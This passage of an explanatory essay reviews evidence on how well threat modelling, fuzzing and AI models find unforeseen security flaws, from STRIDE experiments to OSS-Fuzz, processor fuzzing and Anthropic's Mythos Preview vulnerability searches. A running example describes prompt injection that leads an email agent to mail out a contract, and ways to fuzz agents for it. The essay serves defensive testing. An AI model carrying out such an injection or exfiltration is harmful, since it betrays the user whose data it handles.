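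In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the system that already had login and access controls. They drew much larger diagrams, and their precision and recall were slightly lower.

*Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018) tested STRIDE per interaction, a variant in which the analyst looks at two connected elements together. For the email agent, that would mean considering the stranger's message and the agent's powers together. In a four-hour lab session, 110 master's students in 27 teams analysed a home-monitoring system. Teams working per interaction found a smaller share of the threats than teams working per element (recall of 0.49 against 0.62, a statistically significant difference), and precision was the same. The per-interaction teams drew larger diagrams, which may explain some of the gap because it gave them more threats to miss.

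*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) reports a repeat of the comparison with 45 students, nearly all in pairs, in a two-hour class. This time the interaction teams did slightly better. The difference was not significant, but the results varied too much to show that the two variants were equally good. One team submitted 63 incorrect threats, and the graders marked a threat as wrong if it had no description. Mbaka and Tuma did not measure recall, so they could not check the original study's main finding.

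### Practitioners

Companies usually discard many of the threats they find with STRIDE because those threats pose little risk. In a variant called eSTRIDE, the team first decides which assets matter most, then follows them through the system from source to destination and skips categories of threat that don't affect them. *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, compared the two methods at a truck maker, whose staff did threat analysis daily, and at a company developing autonomous driving, whose staff were new to it. At each company, one team of three or four used STRIDE and another used eSTRIDE on the same system.

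The eSTRIDE teams found at least twice as many high-priority threats as the other teams, with 8 against 4 at the truck maker and 15 against 6 at the second company. The totals for correct threats were closer, at 13 against 12 and 32 against 40. But each company had only one team per method, so the difference could be due to the people rather than the method.

The teams' lists overlapped little. At the truck maker, the two teams found 19 correct threats in total, of which 6 were on both lists. At the other company, 14 of 58 were on both. Each team missed between 31% and 45% of the total for its company. Some of these misses were judgements rather than oversights. In places where the truck maker's eSTRIDE team found an attack, the STRIDE team had considered the possibility and dismissed it with remarks such as "Repudiation is not a problem."

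The truck maker's STRIDE team also described 15 threats too vaguely to check. For one, the team wrote only that a phone could be hacked. In the study's first version, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) excluded these threats and gave the team a precision of 1. The later version counts them as wrong, which lowers the team's precision to 0.4.

| Study and method | Participants | Precision | Recall | Correct threats per hour, as reported | Per person-hour, roughly |
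|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | 41 students, 10 teams | 0.81 | 0.36 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Scandariato and colleagues, third year | 16 students, 4 teams | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tuma and Scandariato, per element | 14 student teams | 0.60 | 0.62 | 4.35 | 1.1 |
| Tuma and Scandariato, per interaction | 13 student teams | 0.60 | 0.49 | 3.27 | 0.8 |
| Mbaka and Tuma, per element | 12 student teams | 0.40 | Not measured | 2.5 | 1.3 |
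| Mbaka and Tuma, per interaction | 10 student teams | 0.43 | Not measured | 3.57 | 1.8 |
| Tuma and colleagues, truck maker, STRIDE | 3 practitioners | 0.4 | Not measured | 3 | 1.0 |
| Tuma and colleagues, truck maker, eSTRIDE | 4 practitioners | 1 | Not measured | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Tuma and colleagues, driving company, STRIDE | 3 practitioners | 0.8 | Not measured | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Tuma and colleagues, driving company, eSTRIDE | 3 practitioners | 0.7 | Not measured | 5.6 | 1.9 |

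The reported hourly rates differ by a factor of more than ten, partly because the researchers counted hours differently. Scandariato and colleagues added up the hours of every student, while the later studies timed each team as a whole. Dividing the later studies' rates by team size brings all the rates to between 0.5 and 2 threats per person-hour. Some differences remain. The figure of 1.8 leaves out the time spent writing up the threats, and falls to 0.9 if that time is included.

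### Two teams in one clinic

Safety engineers look for accidents in much the same way, and their lists overlap just as little. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) studied a London service in which pharmacists manage patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two groups, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks with the same facilitators. One group spent two hours brainstorming with "what if" questions and listed 61 risks. The other spent six hours, including lunch, going through the ways each step could fail, and listed 72.

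Fewer than half of the risks on each list appeared on the other. Neither list overlapped much with the risks the service already knew about from incident investigations, staff interviews and board meetings. The groups used different methods, which could explain the mismatch, but Potts and colleagues also cite a study by Shebl and colleagues in which two groups used the same method on the same process and found few of the same risks.

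How much the lists overlap depends on what counts as the same risk. One group wrote that staff might not know about a patient's transport needs, and the other wrote that staff might not know about special requirements. Two researchers who compared the lists agreed only moderately at first and had to add a category for partial matches. Even so, a single workshop misses many risks that a similar group would list.

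### Threat models written by language models

A language model can read a system description and produce a threat model in minutes. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two deliberately insecure applications, one of them a bank with an AI customer-support assistant. The study compared Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which is based on STRIDE, with the researchers' own tool, ThreMoLIA, which combines GPT-5 with catalogues such as ATLAS and OWASP's lists. Both tools received diagrams and descriptions of the applications but not the list of flaws.

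ThreMoLIA's best results covered 65 of the 70 known flaws, and Microsoft's tool covered 39. ThreMoLIA covered all ten flaws in the bank's AI assistant, and Microsoft's tool covered none of them. This is the best evidence here that up-to-date catalogues help, although GPT-5's training data probably included such attacks anyway.

The comparison favours ThreMoLIA in some ways. Its score for the bank combines two runs that used extra documentation. With only the data-flow diagram, it covered 46 of the bank's 63 flaws, against 35 for Microsoft's tool. Adamov and colleagues did not count irrelevant threats against either tool, so listing more threats could raise a score but never lower it. GPT-5's training data might also have included the two applications, although the researchers renamed both to reduce that risk.

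Other tests had less promising results, but they measured how well language models sort threats that somebody has already described, which is weak evidence of how well they can think of threats. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) had five models sort threats to 5G mobile networks into the STRIDE categories, and the highest accuracy was 72%. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations on the same kind of task. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or well enough to be reliable. Much stronger models have come out since these tests, so the scores probably understate what a team could get today.

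Mbaka and Tuma's 2024 paper is a registered report, a study design published before the main data are collected. Participants receive a list of threats, half real and half made up, and decide which are real. Some also get a data-flow diagram, advice from ChatGPT or both. Mbaka and Tuma tried the design on 41 students and planned to run it with professionals. The full study could show whether AI advice helps people check threats more accurately, which matters because checking takes much of an analyst's time. But it wouldn't measure how well people find threats themselves, since participants start from a finished list.

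### Recall depends on a list that somebody wrote

Researchers need a reference list of threats to calculate recall. Scandariato and colleagues used the entries in Microsoft's own threat trees that applied to the newspaper system. Tuma wrote a list for each team's diagram in the 2018 experiment. *ThreatModeling-LLM* (2024), on banking systems, uses 50 examples that people made with Microsoft's tool and then checked by hand. A language model could match those examples perfectly and still miss every threat that both the tool and the checkers had missed.

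Recall also depends on the length of the answer list. Teams in the 2018 experiment found about 13 correct threats on average, compared with about 21 in the first study. Their recall was still much higher, because their answer lists contained about 23 threats rather than about 60.

A threat that nobody has thought of isn't on any list, so a team isn't penalised for missing it. Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as correct only if it matched an entry in one of the trees, and counted any other threat as an error. A team that proposed a new kind of attack would therefore have lowered its precision, unless the graders had interpreted an existing entry broadly enough to include it.

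Adamov and colleagues used deliberately insecure applications because experts disagree with each other and overlook things. This guarantees that the flaws on the list exist, but people had to know about them to put them there, so the method can't measure the discovery of new classes of flaw either. Comparing two teams requires no list, but it reveals only the threats that at least one team thought of. Potts and colleagues acknowledge that risks "can never be fully known".

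A better experiment would test whether participants can find a real attack they haven't heard of. For example, researchers could train a language model only on text from before September 2022, give it the design of an email agent and see whether it identified prompt injection as a threat. None of these studies included anything like this. It would be harder with people, because most security experts have heard of the famous attacks.

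### The use of an incomplete threat model

A defender of threat modelling can reply that the list doesn't have to be complete, because its purpose is to direct later design and testing. There is a little evidence for this. In the third year of their study, Scandariato and colleagues had four teams write requirements for login and access control before and after using STRIDE. The first time, every team neglected login, even though the instructions asked for it. Afterwards, the teams required hard-to-guess passwords, encryption of login traffic and sessions that expire. They also planned for failure, for instance by requiring audit records in case someone got around the access rules. The researchers present these observations as preliminary. There were only four teams and no comparison group, and people often do better on a second attempt.

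Planning for failure is the most useful part of threat modelling for unforeseen attacks. If the threat model shows that a contract could leave through the agent's outgoing mail, the maker can require the employee's approval for every new recipient. That would stop a thief from mailing the contract out, whether they used prompt injection or a method nobody had described. The diagram also gives testers a sensible place to start, at the trust boundaries, where the teams at the two automotive companies found many of the high-priority threats.

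However, focusing on some parts of a system leaves less attention for others. With eSTRIDE, a team saves time by leaving out parts that seem to handle nothing important, and a logging library like Log4j would have been easy to leave out. Microsoft missed many integer overflows in Windows because it was concentrating on other bugs. A threat model can also make a team overconfident. The students in the first study missed most of the threats on the answer list without realizing it, and a company in the same position might take its finished threat model as a reason to test less.

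## Fuzzing and its record

Fuzzing has found tens of thousands of flaws, but very few new classes of flaw. It is an obvious candidate for finding unforeseen attacks, because a fuzzer needs no list of threats and tries millions of inputs, including many that no analyst would have written down.

### Random characters on Unix

The idea for fuzzing came when a researcher dialled in to a Unix machine from home and rain made the phone line noisy, adding stray characters that kept crashing ordinary programs. To study such crashes, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, wrote a program called fuzz that produced up to 100,000 random characters at a time. They fed these characters to 88 standard utilities, such as editors, compilers and mail programs. They counted a utility as failing if it crashed or hung, but didn't check whether its output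 was correct.

On each of the six fully tested systems, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities failed. IBM's version of Unix had been through commercial product testing and had the lowest rate, but 12 of its 49 utilities still failed. Many of the failing programs wrote past the end of an array, and two used the same unsafe input function that the Morris worm had exploited the year before.

Three decades after the original study, Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2020) repeated the test with much the same simple tools in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*. According to their announcement on the DynInst_API mailing list, *A new report fuzz testing*, random characters still broke 9 of 74 utilities on Linux (12%) and 15 of 78 on FreeBSD (19%).

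### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Random input rarely gets far into a program that expects a particular format, because the program rejects it at the first check. Modern fuzzers get further by tracking which parts of the code each input runs. Ding and Le Goues describe the procedure in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*. The fuzzer starts with a pool of sample inputs, called seeds. It picks one, mutates it (for example by flipping a bit) and runs the program on the result. If the program fails, the fuzzer reports the input. If the program doesn't fail but runs code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer adds the new input to the pool. It repeats this process until time runs out.

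Suppose the email agent opens attachments in an invented format, and every valid file must start with the letters MEMO. A byte has 256 possible values, so four random bytes spell MEMO about once in 4.3 billion tries (256⁴). At a thousand tests per second, a match takes about 50 days on average.

Now suppose the program checks one letter at a time and stops at the first wrong one. The fuzzer starts from "aaaa" and sets one randomly chosen byte to a random value. The chance of putting M in the first byte is 1/4 × 1/256, or 1 in 1,024. When that happens, the program runs the second check, which no earlier input had reached, so the fuzzer keeps "Maaa" and makes further changes to it.

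| Input being mutated | Change needed | New code reached | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| aaaa | M in first place | Check of the second letter | 1,024 |
| Maaa | E in second place | Check of the third letter | 1,024 |
| MEaa | M in third place | Check of the fourth letter | 1,024 |
| MEMa | O in fourth place | The rest of the program | 1,024 |

The total is 4,096 tries, or about four seconds, if the fuzzer always mutates its newest input. If it picks at random from its growing pool of inputs, it needs about ten seconds.

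The trick fails if the program compares all four letters in one step, because three correct letters then give the same result as none. Some fuzzers deal with this by recording the values the program compares. A person can also supply a valid file as a seed, so the fuzzer starts with input that passes the check. Checksums, which let a program reject any file that has been altered, are harder to get past. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* recommends removing them from the program before testing.

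Reaching faulty code doesn't always expose the fault. A program that reads ten bytes too many usually gets whatever data is there and keeps running. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, was an over-read of this kind that put servers' private keys at risk. Böhme and Cadar (2020), in *Fuzzing*, explain that testers identify bugs with sanitizers, which add checks to the program. AddressSanitizer stops the program as soon as it accesses memory it shouldn't. Other sanitizers catch operations that the programming language leaves undefined, the use of uninitialized memory, and conflicts between parts of a program that use the same data at once. Each sanitizer detects a type of mistake that someone already understood.

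### OSS-Fuzz

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016 to fuzz important open-source software continuously and for free. Each project's developers write fuzz targets, short functions that pass the fuzzer's bytes to some part of their code. After five months the service covered 47 projects, ran 10 trillion inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017, *OSS-Fuzz*). By May 2025, over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs had been found and fixed across 1,000 projects, according to the project's own page, OSS-Fuzz. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026), Google's statement from July 2026, gives only a rough count of "tens of thousands of bugs".

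Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2026), in *Does Programming Language Matter?*, analysed 61,444 OSS-Fuzz bugs from 559 projects. Their total is higher than Google's partly because it includes bugs that developers decided not to fix. OSS-Fuzz had labelled 23.5% of the bugs as vulnerabilities, close to the share in 2017. The study excluded more than half of all OSS-Fuzz projects because they had fewer than ten bugs. Some of these projects had only just joined. For the others, Shirai and colleagues thought badly set up fuzzing was a more likely explanation than clean code.

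Most of the flaws are fairly mild. Ding and Le Goues sorted 23,907 bugs reported up to October 2020 and found that 52% mainly made a program unavailable, for instance by crashing it or using up its memory. Another 23% were logic errors such as integer overflows, and 14% were faulty reads that could expose data. Buffer overflow writes, which can let an attacker run code, made up 2%. The mix depends on the programming language. In C and C++, where programmers manage memory themselves, about half the bugs in the newer study involved memory or other resources, while in Python 79% involved the order in which the program ran its steps.

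Much of the record is old mistakes in new code. Shirai and colleagues cite an earlier study of about 23,000 OSS-Fuzz bugs, 77% of which came from recent code changes. Catching such bugs quickly is useful, but they aren't new kinds of flaw. A new kind wouldn't show up in the totals anyway, because Shirai and colleagues assigned every type of crash to one of seven broad CWE categories. A flaw with an unfamiliar cause would have been counted in a familiar category.

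Kilian and Ingram say that OSS-Fuzz has a near-zero false positive rate, and contrast it with AI code scanners that overwhelm maintainers with mistaken reports. A fuzzer supplies the input that caused the failure, so developers can check it. But Ding and Le Goues found that 13% of OSS-Fuzz's reports were flaky, meaning the input didn't reliably reproduce the failure. Developers had left 86% of the flaky ones unfixed, and some may not have been faults in the software.

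### The cost of the next flaw

A company whose fuzzers have stopped finding anything new may want to know how much it would help to add computing power. Böhme and Falk (2020) studied this question in *Fuzzing*, using two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL. They ran LibFuzzer for six hours on each of 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz and 25 from a Google test suite whose programs each contain at least one known vulnerability. They ran AFL for four days on five other programs and for three months on a sixth. Including repetitions, the runs took more than four years of processor time. They counted vulnerabilities, crashes and newly covered code.

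They found that adding machines greatly speeds up finding the same flaws. A single machine needed an average of 5 hours and 40 minutes to expose a set of vulnerabilities in the Google suite, and 512 machines would need less than a minute. Finding further flaws in the same time took far more machines. Each doubling of the machines added roughly the same number of new findings, so the total grew with the logarithm of the number of machines. If 100 times the original number of machines finds five new flaws, 10,000 times the original number finds at most five more.

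The reason is that some flaws are much rarer than others. Let *pᵢ* be the chance that one random input exposes flaw *i*. Adding up the chances of finding each flaw within *n* inputs gives the expected number found:

S(*n*) = Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)^*n*].

With *m* times as many machines, a fuzzer tries *m* times as many inputs in the same time. Doubling the inputs nearly doubles the chance of finding a particular rare flaw. But suppose a program has many flaws, and one input in 1,000 exposes the most common, one in 2,000 the next, one in 4,000 the next, and so on. After a million inputs, the fuzzer has almost certainly found the flaws much more common than one in a million, and almost none of those much rarer. Another million inputs bring, on average, one more flaw. The next takes two million more, and the one after that four million. To find ten more flaws than it found in the first million inputs,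 the fuzzer needs about a thousand times as many inputs.

A doubling can also reveal many flaws if many are about equally rare. One of Böhme and Falk's simulations spread 1,000 flaws over 32 halvings of probability, or about 31 new flaws per doubling. The pattern does not hold if all flaws are equally common or if only one is left. Böhme and Falk inferred that real flaws vary in rarity as their model assumes, because the curves from the experiments looked like those from the simulation.

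The evidence is better for code coverage than for vulnerabilities, since only the 25 programs in the Google suite allowed a count of vulnerabilities. Böhme and Falk simulated large clusters instead of running them. For each doubling of machines, they halved the times at which one machine had made its discoveries. This assumes that machines share every useful input instantly, so a real cluster would need more machines to get the same results. In a small trial with 32 fuzzers running side by side, those that didn't share inputs did little better than fuzzers with no coverage feedback. With AFL, the return from each doubling shrank rather than staying constant in three of the six programs.

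The result also applies only to a given fuzzer on a given target, as security researchers pointed out when Böhme and Falk asked for reactions on Twitter. With a different setup, the search starts over, and the easy flaws come first. In the MEMO example, coverage feedback cut the number of tries about a millionfold, a gain few companies could match by buying machines. People had already widely fuzzed and audited the image-processing programs ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick, and one expert thought no easy flaws remained. Gaynor's *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* reports that after both were added to OSS-Fuzz, the service found security issues in each within hours, and more than 425 across the two. A defender whose fuzzer now needs many more machines to find each new flaw therefore can't assume that an attacker with another fuzzer needs as many.

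### Flaws that survived years of fuzzing

Fuzzers most often miss a flaw because they never run the faulty code. In December 2024 a researcher at GitHub found 29 vulnerabilities in GStreamer, which handles audio and video on many Linux computers. OSS-Fuzz had been testing GStreamer for seven years, but with only two active fuzzers, which reached about 19% of the code. OpenSSL, by comparison, had 139 fuzzers. GitHub partly blames false confidence, because developers who have enrolled a project in OSS-Fuzz may assume it is protected and stop checking. Some enrolled projects don't build, so they aren't being tested.

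Coverage figures can also leave out code that users depend on. OSS-Fuzz reached about 60% of Poppler, a library for displaying PDF files. The document viewer that used Poppler on Ubuntu also relied on a library for DjVu, another document format. That library wasn't in the OSS-Fuzz build, and it contained a flaw that let an attacker take over a computer when someone opened a malicious file. In Exiv2, which handles information stored with photographs, flaws survived in the code that writes files. Researchers tend to focus on the code that reads them, because it is more obviously exposed.

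OpenSSL was far better covered, but The Hacker News (2024) reports that Google found a memory flaw there that had probably existed for two decades. Fuzz targets written by a language model exposed the flaw, which the existing human-written targets could not have done. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* lists another OpenSSL flaw that was 25 years old and surfaced when researchers repaired broken fuzz targets.

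A fuzzer can run every line of a program and still miss bugs. GitHub describes a function that divides by zero only when a number controlled by a visitor has one exact value. The fuzzer ran the function 1,910 times without hitting that value, and coverage feedback didn't help because every other value followed the same path. Ordinary coverage also ignores the order in which pieces of code run, even though that order can decide whether a failure occurs.

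Fuzzers stay fast by keeping inputs small and tests short, so they miss flaws that need large inputs or long runs. AFL limits inputs to about a megabyte, but one flaw in libxml2, a library for reading structured documents, needs more than two gigabytes. A flaw in Poppler appears only after a counter has passed four billion and returned to zero. The program then releases memory it is still using, a mistake called use-after-free. Triggering this flaw took 12 hours in a demonstration, while fuzzers often allow each test a few milliseconds. Attackers may not be able to wait 12 hours either, but fuzzers with such short limits also miss many flaws that take only a few seconds to trigger.

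### When fuzzing leads to a new class

The surviving flaws whose causes are described here belonged to well-known classes, such as integer overflow and use-after-free. The fuzzers missed them because of where they were or what it took to trigger them. With a new class of flaw, people may not recognize an example even if a fuzzer triggers it.

This happened in the first study, when random characters crashed csh, the program in which many Unix users typed their commands. Miller and colleagues found that csh put the user's text into an error message and then used that message as a printing template. This is a format string flaw, and they found it ten years before the date that scut gives for public knowledge of this type of bug. They thought it was among their most interesting errors, explained it correctly and recommended a safer printing function. Elsewhere in the paper they warned that buffer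 overflows could be security holes, but they didn't say so about this flaw.

People understood the class of flaw behind Log4Shell before they built a fuzzer check for it. An attack on Log4j doesn't crash the program, because looking things up on another computer was one of Log4j's features. In December 2021, after the flaw became public, Google and the company Code Intelligence gave OSS-Fuzz's Java fuzzer a check that reports lookups an outsider can redirect. Specialized checks like this may explain why Shirai and colleagues found failures of protection mechanisms only in Java projects.

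Processor fuzzing is the best example of a new oracle leading to discoveries that people had not already made. A processor that leaks secrets through its cache still produces correct results, so a fuzzer that waits for crashes misses the leak. Spectre's publication in 2018 gave researchers a reason to write down what a processor should be allowed to reveal. In 2022 Oleksii Oleksenko and colleagues published Revizor, a fuzzer built around such a description, called a contract. A simple contract might allow the cache to reveal which addresses a program uses, but nothing about work the processor did after a wrong prediction and then discarded.

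Revizor generates short random programs and runs each one on many inputs. It uses a model of the contract to find inputs that should leave identical traces, then measures the traces they actually leave in the cache. If two traces that should match differ, the processor has leaked information that the contract does not allow it to leak. This tests a metamorphic relation, as does running the email agent with and without an extra advertisement in its inbox.

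Revizor automatically detected Spectre and several other known leaks on Intel processors, along with some unknown variants. This showed that the oracle worked, but most of what it found was already known. In 2023 the team made the tests up to a hundred times faster and found two new types of leak, one in division and one in string comparison. Both come from guesses the processor makes to save time, so they could count as new classes of leak or as further members of the Spectre family.

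Tavis Ormandy, a researcher at Google, used a different comparison to find Zenbleed, which he disclosed in July 2023. He generated random programs and ran each one twice, once normally and once with added instructions that made the processor finish each step before starting the next. The added instructions should change only the speed, so different results meant there was a fault in the processor. He had no source code to measure coverage on, so he guided the search with the processor's built-in counters of internal events, such as incorrect predictions.

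Zenbleed affected AMD's Zen 2 processors, which had been on sale for four years. After certain wrong guesses, the processor failed to correctly restore its registers (the small stores holding the data it is working on). A program could then read fragments of other programs' data, including passwords. Ormandy compared the mistake to use-after-free, a class of bug long known in software but unfamiliar in processors. Existing defences against Spectre did not stop the leak, so AMD had to correct the processor's internal code. Zenbleed is a new class only if the same mistake in a different layer counts as a new cause.

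Fuzzers have also found new techniques within an existing class. In 2021 a fuzzer called Blacksmith varied the timing and order of reads from memory chips and checked for flipped bits. It found patterns that defeated the built-in protection against Rowhammer in all 40 memory modules tested. The oracle was easy to build, and the hard part was finding the right pattern among a huge number of possible ones, a kind of search that fuzzers do well.

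In the processor cases, a person first had to decide which two results ought to match. Machines then did the searching and found flaws that the manufacturers and many outside experts had missed. Because these are successful cases, they don't show how often the approach works.

### What carries over to language models

An email agent has no equivalent of the MEMO check. Any text is a valid input, and another language model can produce thousands of plausible emails in an afternoon. But testing is slower than with ordinary software, where a fuzzer may run a thousand inputs a second. Each run of an agent can take several seconds and cost money, and the tester has to restore the mailbox afterward so that one test doesn't affect the next.

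Coverage feedback doesn't transfer easily either. Ordinary software takes different branches for different inputs, while a typical language model performs much the same arithmetic whatever it reads. In 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed counting the units in a neural network that a set of tests activates. But Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues reported in 2020 that tests designed to raise this count on image classifiers found fewer defects and used less natural inputs. The software around the model may give better feedback. A fuzzer could keep any email that makes the agent use a new tool or combine tools in a new order, although this wouldn't help it find an email that only changes the wording of a summary.

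The bigger problem is the oracle. If another language model judges the agent's behaviour and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless tests, a million such tests produce about a thousand false alarms. Somebody has to read them all, and might mistake a new kind of failure for another false alarm.

OSS-Fuzz usually ignores a crash that it can't reproduce. This is sensible for a program, but it would discard many prompt injections, because the same text may work on one run and fail on the next. This variation also makes comparing two runs of an email agent less conclusive than comparing two runs of a processor. The agent may write to a different colleague by chance, so the tester has to run both versions of the test many times and compare how often each recipient appears.

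These difficulties are smaller for rules that the surrounding software can check exactly, such as a rule that the employee must approve every new recipient. A fuzzer can treat any message sent to a new recipient without approval as a failure, keep testing for as long as the budget allows, and perhaps find a way around the rule that nobody had considered.

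## AI models searching software

A fuzzer tries inputs without using any information about what a program is for. A language model can read the source code and find places where the programmer assumed something without checking it, so it can flag possible flaws that would never cause a crash. Most recorded searches have still looked for crashes, because crashes are easy to confirm. Most findings published so far belong to known classes of flaws.

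### How the search works

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic searched software for vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos Preview, a language model it announced in April 2026 and at first gave only to selected organisations. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system and ask the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code and forms a hypothesis, for instance that one function never checks the length of a file name. It runs the program to test the hypothesis, adding diagnostic code if necessary, and tries another if the first one fails. It finishes by either stating that it found no bug or submitting a bug report with a working demonstration.

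To search a large program, the researchers first have the model score every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. In the email agent, a file that only sets button colours would score 1, and the file that opens attachments would score 5. The researchers then run many copies of the model at once, each concentrating on a different file. Another copy then reads each bug report and judges whether the bug is real and important. Human reviewers check the most severe bugs before anyone tells the program's maintainers.

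The team concentrated on memory errors, partly because AddressSanitizer, the memory checker that fuzzers also use, can confirm them. All 112 bugs that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, reported in the Firefox browser were real. But relying on AddressSanitizer limits what the search can find. A model that found an unfamiliar kind of mistake would need another way to demonstrate it, and the reviewing copy of the model might dismiss the report as uninteresting.

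### Planted and real flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest for systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Seven teams reached the final, and DARPA announced the results in August 2025. The finalists' systems combined language models with fuzzing and other conventional tools. The organisers had planted flaws in copies of real programs, and a system proved it had found one by supplying an input that set off a sanitizer.

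Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77%) and repaired 43. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37%. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 6 in C programs and 12 in Java programs, and produced repairs for 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

The organisers knew which flaws they had planted, so they could tell that none of the seven systems had found 16 of those flaws. A company that ran only one of the systems would have missed more. Nobody knows how many real flaws the programs contained, so the share that the systems missed can't be calculated. Neither result shows whether the systems can find new classes of flaw, because the planted flaws and the sanitizers were both based on known kinds of failure.

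### Two old bugs and their price

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw was in code that tracks which parts of a transmission have arrived. A missing check let a stranger send a position number far outside the valid range. This made the program's arithmetic overflow, so the number counted as both below one limit and above another. The program then ran code that should have been unreachable, and the machine crashed. Missing checks and integer overflows are both long-known types of flaw, so this was a new instance of known types, although the combination was hard to spot.

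The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that people have fuzzed very heavily. FFmpeg used one number to mean "empty", but a counter could reach the same number if a single frame of video had more than 65,000 parts. FFmpeg would then write outside the proper area of memory, which is again a familiar class of flaw. Normal frames have only a handful of parts, and a fuzzer is very unlikely to build one with so many by chance, but a reader of the code can see the clash without building the frame.

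The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. The FFmpeg search took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000.

### Different runs of the same model

Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, measured how much AI models' attacks vary from run to run. Four models each attacked the same server 100 times with the same prompt. The server had three deliberate weaknesses: a web shop open to SQL injection, a login with a weak password and a file server that let anyone in.

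| Model | Distinct strategies in 100 runs | Runs that exploited everything |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 56 |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 69 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28 | 61 |

Claude's figures aren't comparable with those of the other three models, because Erdem accidentally ran it with a setting that makes output more random, and an overloaded service cut short 39 of its runs. Among the other three, the model with the fewest strategies succeeded most often.

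These models were small or old by 2026 standards, and attacking a live server is a different task from reading code. Erdem's software also made the models follow a fixed list of phases, which may have made their runs more alike. Even so, a model shouldn't be judged by one attempt, since even the best of the four failed in 15 of 100 runs.

But all these strategies led to the same three weaknesses, so varying the runs does not necessarily produce different findings. Carlini and colleagues give each copy of the model its own file because copies might otherwise report the same bug hundreds of times. A defender who wants to find different flaws probably gains more by changing where the model starts than by repeating the same run.

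### From 23,019 findings to 126 entries

Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could secure their own software. They found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about the first month. Anthropic separately used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it reported 23,019 flaws of all severities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the status of the more serious ones as of 22 May.

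| Stage | Open-source findings |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws disclosed to maintainers | about 530 |
| Patched | 75 |
| Patched and described in a public advisory | 65 |

The reviewers found that 90.6% of the reports they checked described real flaws, but they agreed that the flaw was high or critical in only 62.4%. Anthropic applies the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 reports and expects nearly 3,900 serious flaws. This estimate holds only if the checked reports are typical of the rest.

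Most of the drop in the table comes from a shortage of people. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, check that no fix exists and write a report. Then the maintainers, often volunteers, must fix it, which takes two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted 1,596 disclosed findings of all severities across 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of those findings.

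Publication takes longer still. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a review by the security company VulnCheck, traced only 126 published CVE entries to the 23,019 findings, or about one in 180. This ratio is a poor measure of how many findings were real, because Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days, with up to 45 more, before it publishes details, and some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it. But the waiting periods don't fully explain the low count. Garrity also found that Anthropic's public ledger still had the 1,611 entries it started with in May, and that more than 150 findings had passed the company's own deadline for disclosure.

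The unpublished findings could include a new class of vulnerability, and outsiders would have no way to tell. The best evidence that they don't comes from Mozilla, which fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox after testing the model. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Mozilla thought the model was as good as elite security researchers but saw no entirely new classes of vulnerability.

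### A better model or a bigger budget

Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June 2026. It found a clear jump in the ability to exploit known flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities published was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Glasswing also included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

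Epoch AI points to curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data. Its developers had reportedly used several AI scanners on it before Mythos Preview, which then found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI infers that the earlier tools had already found nearly everything the new model could find. That is plausible, but curl may still have many flaws that all these tools miss.

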